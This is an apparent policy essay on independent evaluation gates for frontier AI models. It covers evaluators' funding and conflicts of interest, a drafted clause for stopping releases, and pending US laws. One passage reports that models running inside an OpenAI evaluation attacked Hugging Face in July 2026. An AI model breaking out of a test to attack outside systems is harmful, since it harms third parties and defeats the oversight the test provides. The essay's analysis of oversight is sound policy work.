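The most familiar conflict of interest arises when the company being tested pays the designers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them.

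Paid evaluation of AI models is already a sizeable business. LMArena runs a popular public ranking of models and sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies. LMArena (2026) announced that these sales had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million within four months of the product's launch. Its customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, which use the evaluations to improve their models. LMArena's ranking doesn't block releases, but if a similar business ran a gate, it would depend for income on the companies whose releases it might have to block.

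Developers can also pay evaluators for work other than testing. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff would work inside Anthropic as evaluators. NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote companies' use of Anthropic's AI tools, and that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict. Selling training data creates another problem, because a company that sells a developer practice networks for training and then tests the model on similar networks is partly testing its own product.

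An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access. METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet it disclosed in a report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Adan and colleagues cite research on "structural capture", in which people who rely on a company's infrastructure avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even though nobody has censored them.

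Free computing credits are part of the same problem, because the developer can withdraw them. Adan and colleagues treat a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, whereas they treat a philanthropic grant as under its control for the funded period. METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would disrupt much of its ordinary work. For the example gate, free credits are hardly worth the conflict of interest, because a hundred runs cost about $43,000, which a serious evaluator should be able to pay.

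An outside designer's independence also depends on who controls the resources for running the test. Adan and colleagues studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that teams who designed an evaluation without controlling its infrastructure were partially independent at most. They saw a similar division of work in a 2025 exercise by an international network of state institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. None of these projects was a gate, and the study relied on published documents, but a designer who wrote the mock network and could run it only on a developer's credits would be in a similar position.

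Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees of AI companies often hold shares they cannot sell for some time. An evaluator with shares in the developer under test gains if the model passes, while one with shares in a rival gains if it fails. Keeping people away from tests of their former employer's models therefore prevents only the first conflict. In the example gate, anyone who still holds shares in any developer could help build the mock network, but shouldn't score the runs or sit on the panel that sets the cutoff.

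An evaluator's hope of a future job at an AI company is harder to detect, because it leaves no record. AI companies pay very well, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on a forum (as elizabethbarnes) that their rapidly rising pay was an obstacle to recruiting. A junior evaluator who expects to apply to a developer next year has an incentive to seem reasonable to it now. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and audit roles.

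Cooling-off periods exclude people who are hard to replace in a field with only a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR has also disclosed that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it worked in a shared research centre that hosts some of those staff. A rule excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody able to run the test. A more practical rule would bar people with these ties from making final decisions and from reviewing their friends' work.

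State bodies have fewer commercial ties, but ministers can change what these bodies work on. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The international network of such institutes also dropped "Safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says the network has "re-focused" on the science of evaluation. Neither change shows that a government altered a test result, but a government that wants its domestic AI industry to grow, or wants to use a model itself, could still cut an evaluator's budget or delay a report.

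### The opposite bias

Evaluators and their funders may also prefer alarming results. Many people join this field because they expect AI to be dangerous, and donors with the same expectation pay for much of the work. METR describes its mission as helping the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes". Its supporters include Longview Philanthropy, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both organisations support work on catastrophic risks. An evaluator that kept finding nothing to worry about might have more trouble raising its next grant. A company that sells protection against cyberattacks would have a similar commercial motive.

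A philanthropic evaluator loses nothing when a false alarm delays a harmless model, just as a developer escapes most of the harm from a missed danger. If the evaluator set the example gate's cutoff by itself, it might well choose 10%.

METR's record is some evidence against a simple version of this worry. METR disclaimed its most dramatic figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, a time horizon of over 270 hours, and reached a reassuring verdict on the model. But outsiders cannot tell whether its disagreement with Anthropic over the AI research threshold reflects better judgment or a more pessimistic outlook.

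Some safeguards limit bias in either direction. Fixing the scoring rules before the first run leaves designers less room to favour a particular result. Separating measurement from campaigning may also help. Epoch AI's *Support us* states that the organisation does no lobbying and takes no position on AI policy. The designer can also use the median of the panel's answers instead of the average. If five experts answer 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the median is 20% and the average is 23%. If the most lenient expert then says 90% instead of 40%, the average rises to 33% and the median stays at 20%. But the median cannot correct a bias that most members share, so the choice of members still matters.

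### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

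The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

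The other plants kept the old system. Independent measurements at plants in both groups showed what the auditors should have found.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people.

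The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This matters for a gate because its purpose is to prevent harm. More truthful reports led the plants to pollute less, probably because their owners now expected the regulator to learn of serious violations and punish them.

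The experiment tested the reforms together, so it gives little indication of how much each one contributed. Adopting only the central pool might not reduce false reports by 80%.

### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest reform to copy. Whoever runs the example gate can collect the money and pay the evaluator the same fee whether the result is "pass", "stop" or "cannot rule out".

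Repeat measurements could work even better for AI models than they did for plants in Gujarat. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor can blame a discrepancy on the weather or the production schedule, but a saved copy of a model stays the same. If one evaluator reports 5 successes in 100 runs and another reports 25 with the same model, tools and network, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so repeating a sample of measurements was enough to reveal a pattern. There are perhaps ten frontier releases a year, so repeating the tests for one in five would produce only two comparisons. The computing is cheap enough to repeat every test, although staffing a second evaluation would be harder.

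Random assignment suits a small field less well, but it prevents developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Such shopping can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. In the example gate, a developer that could privately try three evaluators and submit only the best result would raise the chance that a model with a true success rate of 20% passes by luck from 4.7% to about 13%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to discourage shopping, but random assignment would prevent it more directly.

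However, if a lottery has only a few evaluators to draw from, each is likely to work with any given developer within a few years. Suppose three organisations can run the example gate and a developer draws one of them each year. The chance that it draws a particular evaluator at least once in five years is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Each evaluator therefore still has a reason to stay on good terms with each developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation to reduce familiarity and the risk of capture, but rotation among three evaluators has the same limit, because the first one soon returns. Each change also loses some of what the previous evaluator had learned about the developer's systems.

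The Gujarat experiment supports paying and checking the people who run tests, but it offers little evidence on how to choose the designers who set thresholds. The auditors there measured emissions against limits that somebody else had set, so a second measurement could show whether they had been truthful. A designer who sets the example gate's cutoff at 10%, 20% or 40% can't be rewarded for accuracy in the same way, because no measurement can show which cutoff is correct. For designers, the best available protections are disclosure, a mixed panel and published reasons.

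### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under test | Money is available whenever a model needs testing | The evaluator may lose a customer by stopping a release |
| Philanthropists | No commercial tie to the developer | Donors can change their priorities and may prefer alarming results |
| The government | The evaluator answers to the public | Ministers control the budget |
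| All developers, through a common pool | No developer pays its own evaluator | The contributors may try to control the pool |
| Insurers | The payer loses money when a dangerous model passes | Insurers bear only the losses they have agreed to cover |

Nonprofits disagree about whether to charge developers. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, because free work would subsidise private companies. That argument has some force, since donors' money could otherwise pay for testing that a rich company can easily afford. SecureBio asks only some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no payment for other assessments. It discloses which applies and never lets payment depend on the result. This rule removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results,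 but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer.

METR accepts neither payment from AI companies nor donations made by or at the direction of frontier companies' employees. Barnes wrote in her forum post that METR was previously open to gifts from individual employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Transluce publishes an independence and transparency policy and took no payment for its pilot with OpenAI.

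An organisation can more easily refuse developers' money if it has other funding. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in 2026 and also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Few evaluators could raise that much, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Even with this funding, METR struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard. Donors also need scrutiny, because one who owns shares in a developer could recreate the conflict of interest that the evaluator avoided by refusing fees.

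Governments can run tests themselves or pay others to build them, as the European Commission has done for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to SecureBio, a consortium led by FAR.AI won the contract, and SecureBio will spend three years supplying ready-made biology tests, building new ones and measuring how human experts perform on them. A contract of several years protects a designer from sudden budget cuts better than annual funding does. But FAR.AI's policy allows it to take fees from developers, and SecureBio accepts payments from some developers to cover its costs, while both build tests for the Commission, which regulates those developers. The Commission should at least know about all such payments, and could forbid them during the contract.

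Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which leading developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10–50 million per company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from the industry and civil society. The fund would set eligibility criteria, then choose and pay the assessors, who would rotate after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

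The contributions would more than cover the computing. A developer that spent $40 billion would contribute $20 million, while 100 runs on each of five mock networks would cost about $215,000. Most of the money could go to staff and to building new networks, which limit the work more than computing does.

The pool is vulnerable because it would have few contributors. In Gujarat, one angry plant owner among hundreds could hardly have threatened the system. If five developers paid equal shares into a voluntary fund, any one of them could cut the fund's income by a fifth by leaving. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first money. The Forum represents the developers, who could then influence the eligibility criteria and keep out the strictest evaluators. A compulsory levy, collected by the state and managed by a board that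 developers do not control, would fix both problems, but it would require a law.

Insurers have done this work before. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection organisations to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An insurer that pays for accidents wants accurate inspections, because it loses money if it misses a fault and loses customers if it condemns sound boilers.

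That balance fails for very large harms. Suppose a dangerous model causes $500 million of damage through extra intrusions and the developer's policy pays at most $50 million. The insurer bears only a tenth of the loss, so it has too little reason to insist on a strict test. If courts do not hold the developer responsible for what criminals do with its model, the insurer may pay nothing. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks are more systemic than those insurers usually handle, and they want clear liability laws first.

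For the example gate, the compulsory levy looks best. The fund would choose a qualified evaluator at random, pay them a fixed fee, and pay another evaluator to repeat the test. It would appoint a separate panel to set the cutoff, so that nobody who chose the 20% cutoff also scored the runs. Until a legislature passes such a levy, a government budget fixed for several years is a reasonable substitute. Under any of these arrangements, though, an evaluator still cannot test a model that the developer refuses to hand over.

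### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. Its lead author is Conrad Stosz, the Forum's chair, and version 1 dates from December 2025. SecureBio helped develop the standard and has published examples of how SecureBio meets the conditions.

| Area | What AEF-1 covers | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | At least open-ended queries and ideally access to the model's internals, with enough computing and time for exploratory tests | Requests a version without safety filters or safety training, and discloses if its access was inadequate |
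| Conflicts of interest | Minimising and disclosing them | Discloses funding and other ties, and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator's control over scope, methods and the presentation of results | Chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports |
| Transparency | Enough detail about methods and results for readers to interpret them | Lists the tests, tools, settings and model versions it used |
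| Sensitive information | Protection of hazardous or confidential material | Lets developers identify confidential business information, but not remove unfavourable findings |

The standard's main benefit so far is making shortfalls visible. SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with Astra instead of the standard's twenty, so readers can give its result less weight. Transluce will use the same format to record the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

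But disclosure doesn't give the evaluator the missing sixteen days, and adoption is voluntary. Evaluators wrote the standard for themselves and report their own compliance. Adan and colleagues add that AEF-1 assesses one evaluation at a time and presupposes that the evaluator already has access. Compliance can show that a particular test took place under decent conditions, but it doesn't guarantee the evaluator the same conditions next year. The standard is also meant for people who test models, so a designer who only sets thresholds could trivially satisfy most of it. A gate could go further by making the conditions binding and recording "cannot rule out" whenever a developer fails to provide them.

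European regulators have begun to consider stricter rules. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission asked experts how independent outside evaluators should be under the Code of Practice and what qualifications they should need.

### A checklist for judging a designer's independence

Hardly any designer will have a perfect answer to every question below. A conflict of interest should count for more if it is undisclosed, or if it involves the person who sets the cutoff rather than a junior programmer.

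1. How much of the organisation's income comes from AI developers, and could it survive the loss of its largest payer?
2. Who chose this designer or evaluator, and could the developer have chosen a more lenient one?
3. Does any payment, bonus or future contract depend on the result?
4. Who supplies the computing and the access to models, and can that supplier withdraw them after an unwelcome verdict?
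5. Do the organisation, its staff or its donors own shares in any developer, including rivals of the one under test?
6. Which staff members have recently worked for a developer, are seeking a job at one or have close friends or partners there, and which decisions do they stay out of?
7. Does the organisation sell developers anything else, such as advice, security products or training data?
8. If it is a state body, can a minister change a threshold, delay a report or dismiss the director because of a result?
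9. Who would gain from an alarming result, and has the organisation ever published a reassuring one?
10. Does anybody else repeat the tests, and do they check stops as well as passes?
11. Can the organisation publish its findings without the developer's consent, and disclose how any redactions affected them?
12. Which of these answers can an outsider verify, and which rest only on the organisation's word?

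## What happens when a model reaches the cutoff, and who decides

A high score can have four kinds of consequence: advice, required safeguards, limits on who may use the model, or a ban on release. So far the example gate has only the ban, which is the easiest to write down but also stops uses that would do little harm.

### From advice to a ban

When the evaluator's role is advisory, it reports the result and the developer decides how to respond. METR's review of Anthropic's AI research threshold worked this way. This arrangement suits a test that nobody trusts yet, because a wrong result does little harm, but it leaves the decision with the company that loses revenue from a delay.

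If the gate requires safeguards, the developer can release the model once its filters and monitoring are good enough. The example gate's score can't show whether they are, because it comes from a model with its safeguards off. The evaluator needs a second test, in which skilled people try to get the protected version to break into the mock network. If they succeed in 25 of 100 attempts, the filters aren't good enough. If they succeed in only 2, a release may be reasonable, provided the testers tried about as hard as criminals would.

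Limiting who can use the model reduces the number of attacks it assists. In the example, society tolerates 10 successful intrusions a year out of 1,000 attempts, and 0.5% of attempts succeed without a model's help. Suppose the developer sells only to vetted security firms, and criminals get hold of the model in 20 of the 1,000 attempts. The other 980 attempts produce 4.9 successes, so society can tolerate 5.1 successes among the 20. That is a success rate of about 25%, compared with 1% if every attempt used the model. Vetting can therefore make a very capable model tolerable, but only if criminals use it in about 20 attempts or fewer, and one careless customer could raise that number.

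A ban is for the remaining cases, where the filters fail and nobody trusts the vetting, and it doesn't have to be permanent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes "release gate regulation", in which a regulator uses independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. If the results are not reassuring, the regulator can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model.

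### Internal use and released weights

A rule about releases does not cover how a developer uses a model internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the case that prompted it.

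The rule for a stopped model should limit internal use to named staff, isolated computers and repair work. Banning all internal use would go too far, because the developer has to run the model to repair it. With these limits, the developer loses the model's help with ordinary programming and research, which may be a large part of the model's value.

Releasing the weights calls for the strictest treatment. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved, and the developer cannot take the copies back. The decision to release should therefore depend only on the model's score with safeguards off, however good the filters are.

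### The consequence clause of the example gate

With these choices made, the clause could read:

1. The developer may not release the model, sell access to it or share its weights before the regulator issues a verdict. The evaluator has 20 business days from the start of working access to the final version, and the regulator then has 5. If the regulator is late, the developer may ask a court to order a verdict.
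2. If the model completes any mock network in more than 11 of 100 runs, the verdict is "stop". If the evaluator lacked the access or the valid runs it needed, the verdict is "cannot rule out". The model then stays unreleased, and the developer has six weeks to supply what was missing.
3. A stop covers the tested model and every version made from it. Inside the company, only named staff may use the model, on isolated and monitored computers, to repair or test it.
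4. The regulator may allow a stopped model's release with safeguards if skilled testers, working against those safeguards, complete each network in no more than 11 of 100 attempts. It may also limit the release to vetted users. Neither option applies to the weights.
5. The developer may submit a repaired version twice. Each retest includes a network that the developer has not seen.
6. Within 10 business days of a verdict, the developer may appeal to an independent review body on the ground that the evaluator made an error or broke the written rules. The body has 20 business days to decide, and a court may review its decision. The model stays unreleased in the meantime.
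7. In an emergency, the responsible minister may let named defenders use a stopped model for up to 30 days, or suspend a released model for up to 30 days. The minister must give the legislature written reasons within three days.
8. A developer that breaks these rules pays more than it earned from the violation.

The limit in the second rule is 11 successes because the rule allows retests. With a single test of 100 runs, the limit could be 13. But with three tries at a limit of 13, a model with a true completion rate of 20% would have about a 13% chance of passing by luck. With a limit of 11, its chance is 1.3% on each test and just under 4% of passing at least one of three. A harmless model with a true rate of 5% would still pass more than 99% of the time.

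Under the sixth rule, developers cannot appeal the 20% threshold itself. Otherwise, developers with finished models waiting would challenge it every time, and the review body would have to set the threshold under heavy pressure. Objections to the threshold should wait for a scheduled revision that applies to every developer.

The emergency power could easily make the rest of the clause ineffective. If criminals were using a stolen model to attack hospitals, defenders might urgently need the stopped model to find flaws before the criminals did. But a government that just wanted a domestic company's model on the market could also call that an emergency. The short limit, the named users and the report to the legislature make this harder, though a determined government with a friendly legislature could still misuse the power.

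### Laws already passed

No law examined here contains a clause like this one. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, the developer defines its own risk tiers and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, usually with some outside evaluation. If a model raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and to fine a developer that refuses. But the Commission has to find the problem first, because general-purpose models don't need its approval before release.

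American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and the law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

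Illinois goes further with SB 315, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their frontier AI safeguards, starting in 2028. Such an audit can catch a developer that breaks its own rule, but it is less useful when the rule is weak. If a developer set a cutoff of 60% in its framework and kept to it, an auditor checking compliance would have nothing to report about a model that scored 50%.

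### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal tries to deal with weak rules as well. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
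| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a framework with its own risk thresholds, follow it and pass a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate |

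The verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would be private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. Each would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence. At least every six months, it would report on the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards, including those for internal use. The Commerce Department and the developer would receive the report at the same time, so the developer could not get it toned down before the department saw it.

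Suppose a verifier reports that a 60% cutoff is too high and recommends 20%. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has 7 days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the department its response, including the verifier's opinion. The July text sets fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches such as denying access or failing to file, but no explicit penalty for refusing the recommendation. The department might close this gap by regulation, since the bill also directs it to set minimum requirements for frameworks and define when corrective action is mandatory.

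The verifier's standard also differs from a capability threshold because it treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. By that standard, a model with benefits of $600 million and expected damage of $500 million is acceptable, even if the damage falls on companies that get none of the benefits. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. This is a defensible way to weigh a technology, but evaluators have no fixed score to test against, and two competent verifiers could reach opposite verdicts if they value the benefits differently.

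The government could stop a model only by emergency order, and only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm covered by the example gate would fall outside this definition, because it comes from many separate intrusions, each causing far less than $1 billion in damage.

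A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The order can apply only to particular users or uses, or only while certain safeguards are missing. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issues an order, unless the danger is too urgent.

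The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lapses after 45 days or 7 days after the ruling, whichever comes first. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30, the ruling comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

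At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. In the example gate, the developer instead has to rule the danger out. Putting the burden of proof on the government makes sense for an emergency power, which interrupts a business that may already have customers. It would be a poor rule for an unreleased model, because a developer could benefit from a lack of evidence. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could review a provisional order only after a final one, so a developer could lose up to 45 days without a judge considering the merits.

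Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so it might be able to afford that. The threat of a court injunction and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably matter more. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by changing the model slightly.

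Under the bill, releasing a model's weights may count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new risk assessment and a public report but not permission. An emergency order issued after the release would bind the developer and those knowingly acting with it, but anyone else with a copy of the weights could keep using them.

Some of the bill's supporters recognize the gap it leaves between ordinary recommendations and emergency orders. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the licensed-verifier model, praised the bill but asked for the government to have the power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. In the example, an official could then make the verifier's advice about a 20% cutoff binding, and the developer would no longer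 make the final decision on its own threshold.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. A new Congress with Democratic majorities meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for frontier safety laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain, because a Republican president can still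 veto them.

### Government review, certification and voluntary promises

Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and believes third-party audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece critical of both approaches. A government agency may have more trouble hiring specialists than a private body that can pay more. The plan becomes a gate only if reviewers can refuse a model and somebody specifies what would justify a refusal.

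Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline for a National AI Charter Act is more explicit about testing. AI companies would need federal charters, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release. Federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. The government would be the evaluator, but the outline does not set the thresholds.

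Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to write safety standards and certify models against them. Certification would have been optional, but it would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed requiring auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, but it set no thresholds for models.

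The White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls and external auditors. OpenAI cited it when announcing its agreements with outside assessors. The accord is voluntary, so it would not be illegal for a company to ignore an auditor's finding, though doing so would break the company's commitment.

### Who writes the thresholds

The table compares the rules by the four roles in a gate.

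| Rule | Sets the threshold | Builds the tests | Runs the tests | Decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Developer | Developer and some outside evaluators | Developer and some outside evaluators | Developer, though the Commission can intervene |
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
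| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Developer, with an auditor checking compliance | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | Developer, within federal minimum requirements | Developer, while the verifier chooses its own methods of review | Developer, with a verifier reviewing the results | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | Licensed private organisation | Licensed private organisation | Licensed private organisation | Developer |
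| Gottheimer's proposal | Open | Open | Government | Open |
| Jayapal's outline | Open | Open | Government | Government, at least in an emergency |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Developer | Developer | Developer, with an outside auditor | Developer |

Every law already passed lets the developer set the threshold. Outsiders don't generally check those thresholds, because California and New York require no independent audit and Illinois requires one only of compliance. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also judge whether a threshold is good enough, which is close to setting it if somebody can enforce their judgment. Only SB 813 clearly assigned outsiders to write standards, and developers were free to ignore them.

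Industry influence may explain part of this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, and amuse on X cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists back provisions of the FRONTIER Act. Legislators may also prefer to make companies publish a threshold because they doubt that they can write a good one themselves for a fast-moving technology.

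### How far a decision maker can rely on an outside verdict

Whoever decides on a release needs to know how much confidence to place in an outside evaluator's verdict. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence the conclusions of a frontier developer's audit deserve. The access levels AL1 to AL3 instead describe what an evaluator can see. The last column below applies the AALs to the example gate.

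| Level | What the audit offers | Use in the example gate |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system | Enough to support a stop |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company | The least that should support a pass |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across more of the company's systems and processes | Would make a pass stronger |
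| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Would support a pass even if nobody trusted the developer |

As with access, letting a model proceed requires more evidence than stopping it. If a model succeeds in only 2 of 100 runs, the regulator has to know that the developer supplied the right model and did not weaken it for the test. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors largely rely on the developer's word for this.

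Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Outside evaluators therefore cannot yet rule out that a developer has deliberately deceived them. A regulator can partly make up for this by requiring a senior executive to sign a statement about the tested model, with heavy penalties if the statement is false, and by repeating a few tests on the model that customers get.

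### Objections to a binding gate

Critics doubt that there are enough qualified evaluators. Amuse on X compares the licensed-verifier plan to bridge inspections that only three firms may do, each with a nine-month wait, and warns that such a shortage can have the same effect as a ban. The shortage looks less severe for a narrow gate. Ten frontier releases a year, each tested by two teams for 20 business days, would take 400 team-days, which two full-time teams could nearly cover. But releases bunch together. If three developers finish in the same month, the gate needs six teams at once, and separate gates for biology or AI research would need their own teams.

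The FRONTIER Act eases the shortage of verifiers by requiring them only for very large developers and letting verifiers subcontract specialised work. The requirement also takes effect up to a year after the first verifier with room for a client gets its licence. The Act protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, which should attract more of them but gives them less reason to be careful. The main threat they still face is losing their licence if a model they verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it.

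Delay is a harder objection to answer. Under the example clause, a first test takes up to five weeks and two retests can add ten more, besides the time for repairs. Customers have to wait, and so do defenders who might have used the model to secure their networks. The evaluator can save some time by preparing on earlier versions, and a screening test can clear weak models within days. The gate is still slow for models near the cutoff, and a society that wants it has to accept that delay for a few models a year.

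Small developers may suffer most from both problems. A full test on five networks costs $215,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions but a heavy expense for a start-up. Amuse on X asks whether a new laboratory could meet the rules before its capital ran out. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by exempting smaller companies from its heaviest duties, but a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A developer with revenue of $4 billion would not need a verifier, even if its model was very good at breaking into networks. The example gate should instead cover any model flagged by a cheap screening test, and a common fund should pay for the full test so that a small company loses time but little money.

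Separate gates in several places would multiply the burden on companies. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard that companies can follow in every state. He has a point, because if ten states each ran a gate that stopped 5% of harmless models, and their errors were independent, a harmless model would have a 40% chance of being stopped somewhere. States could avoid most of this by accepting one another's test results.

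The July version of the FRONTIER Act is blunter. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The bill's text would also bar states from requiring approval before a release, so a state could not adopt the example gate. Trahan's revision would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is the better choice while no federal gate exists, because a single rulebook without a gate would rule one out anywhere in the country.

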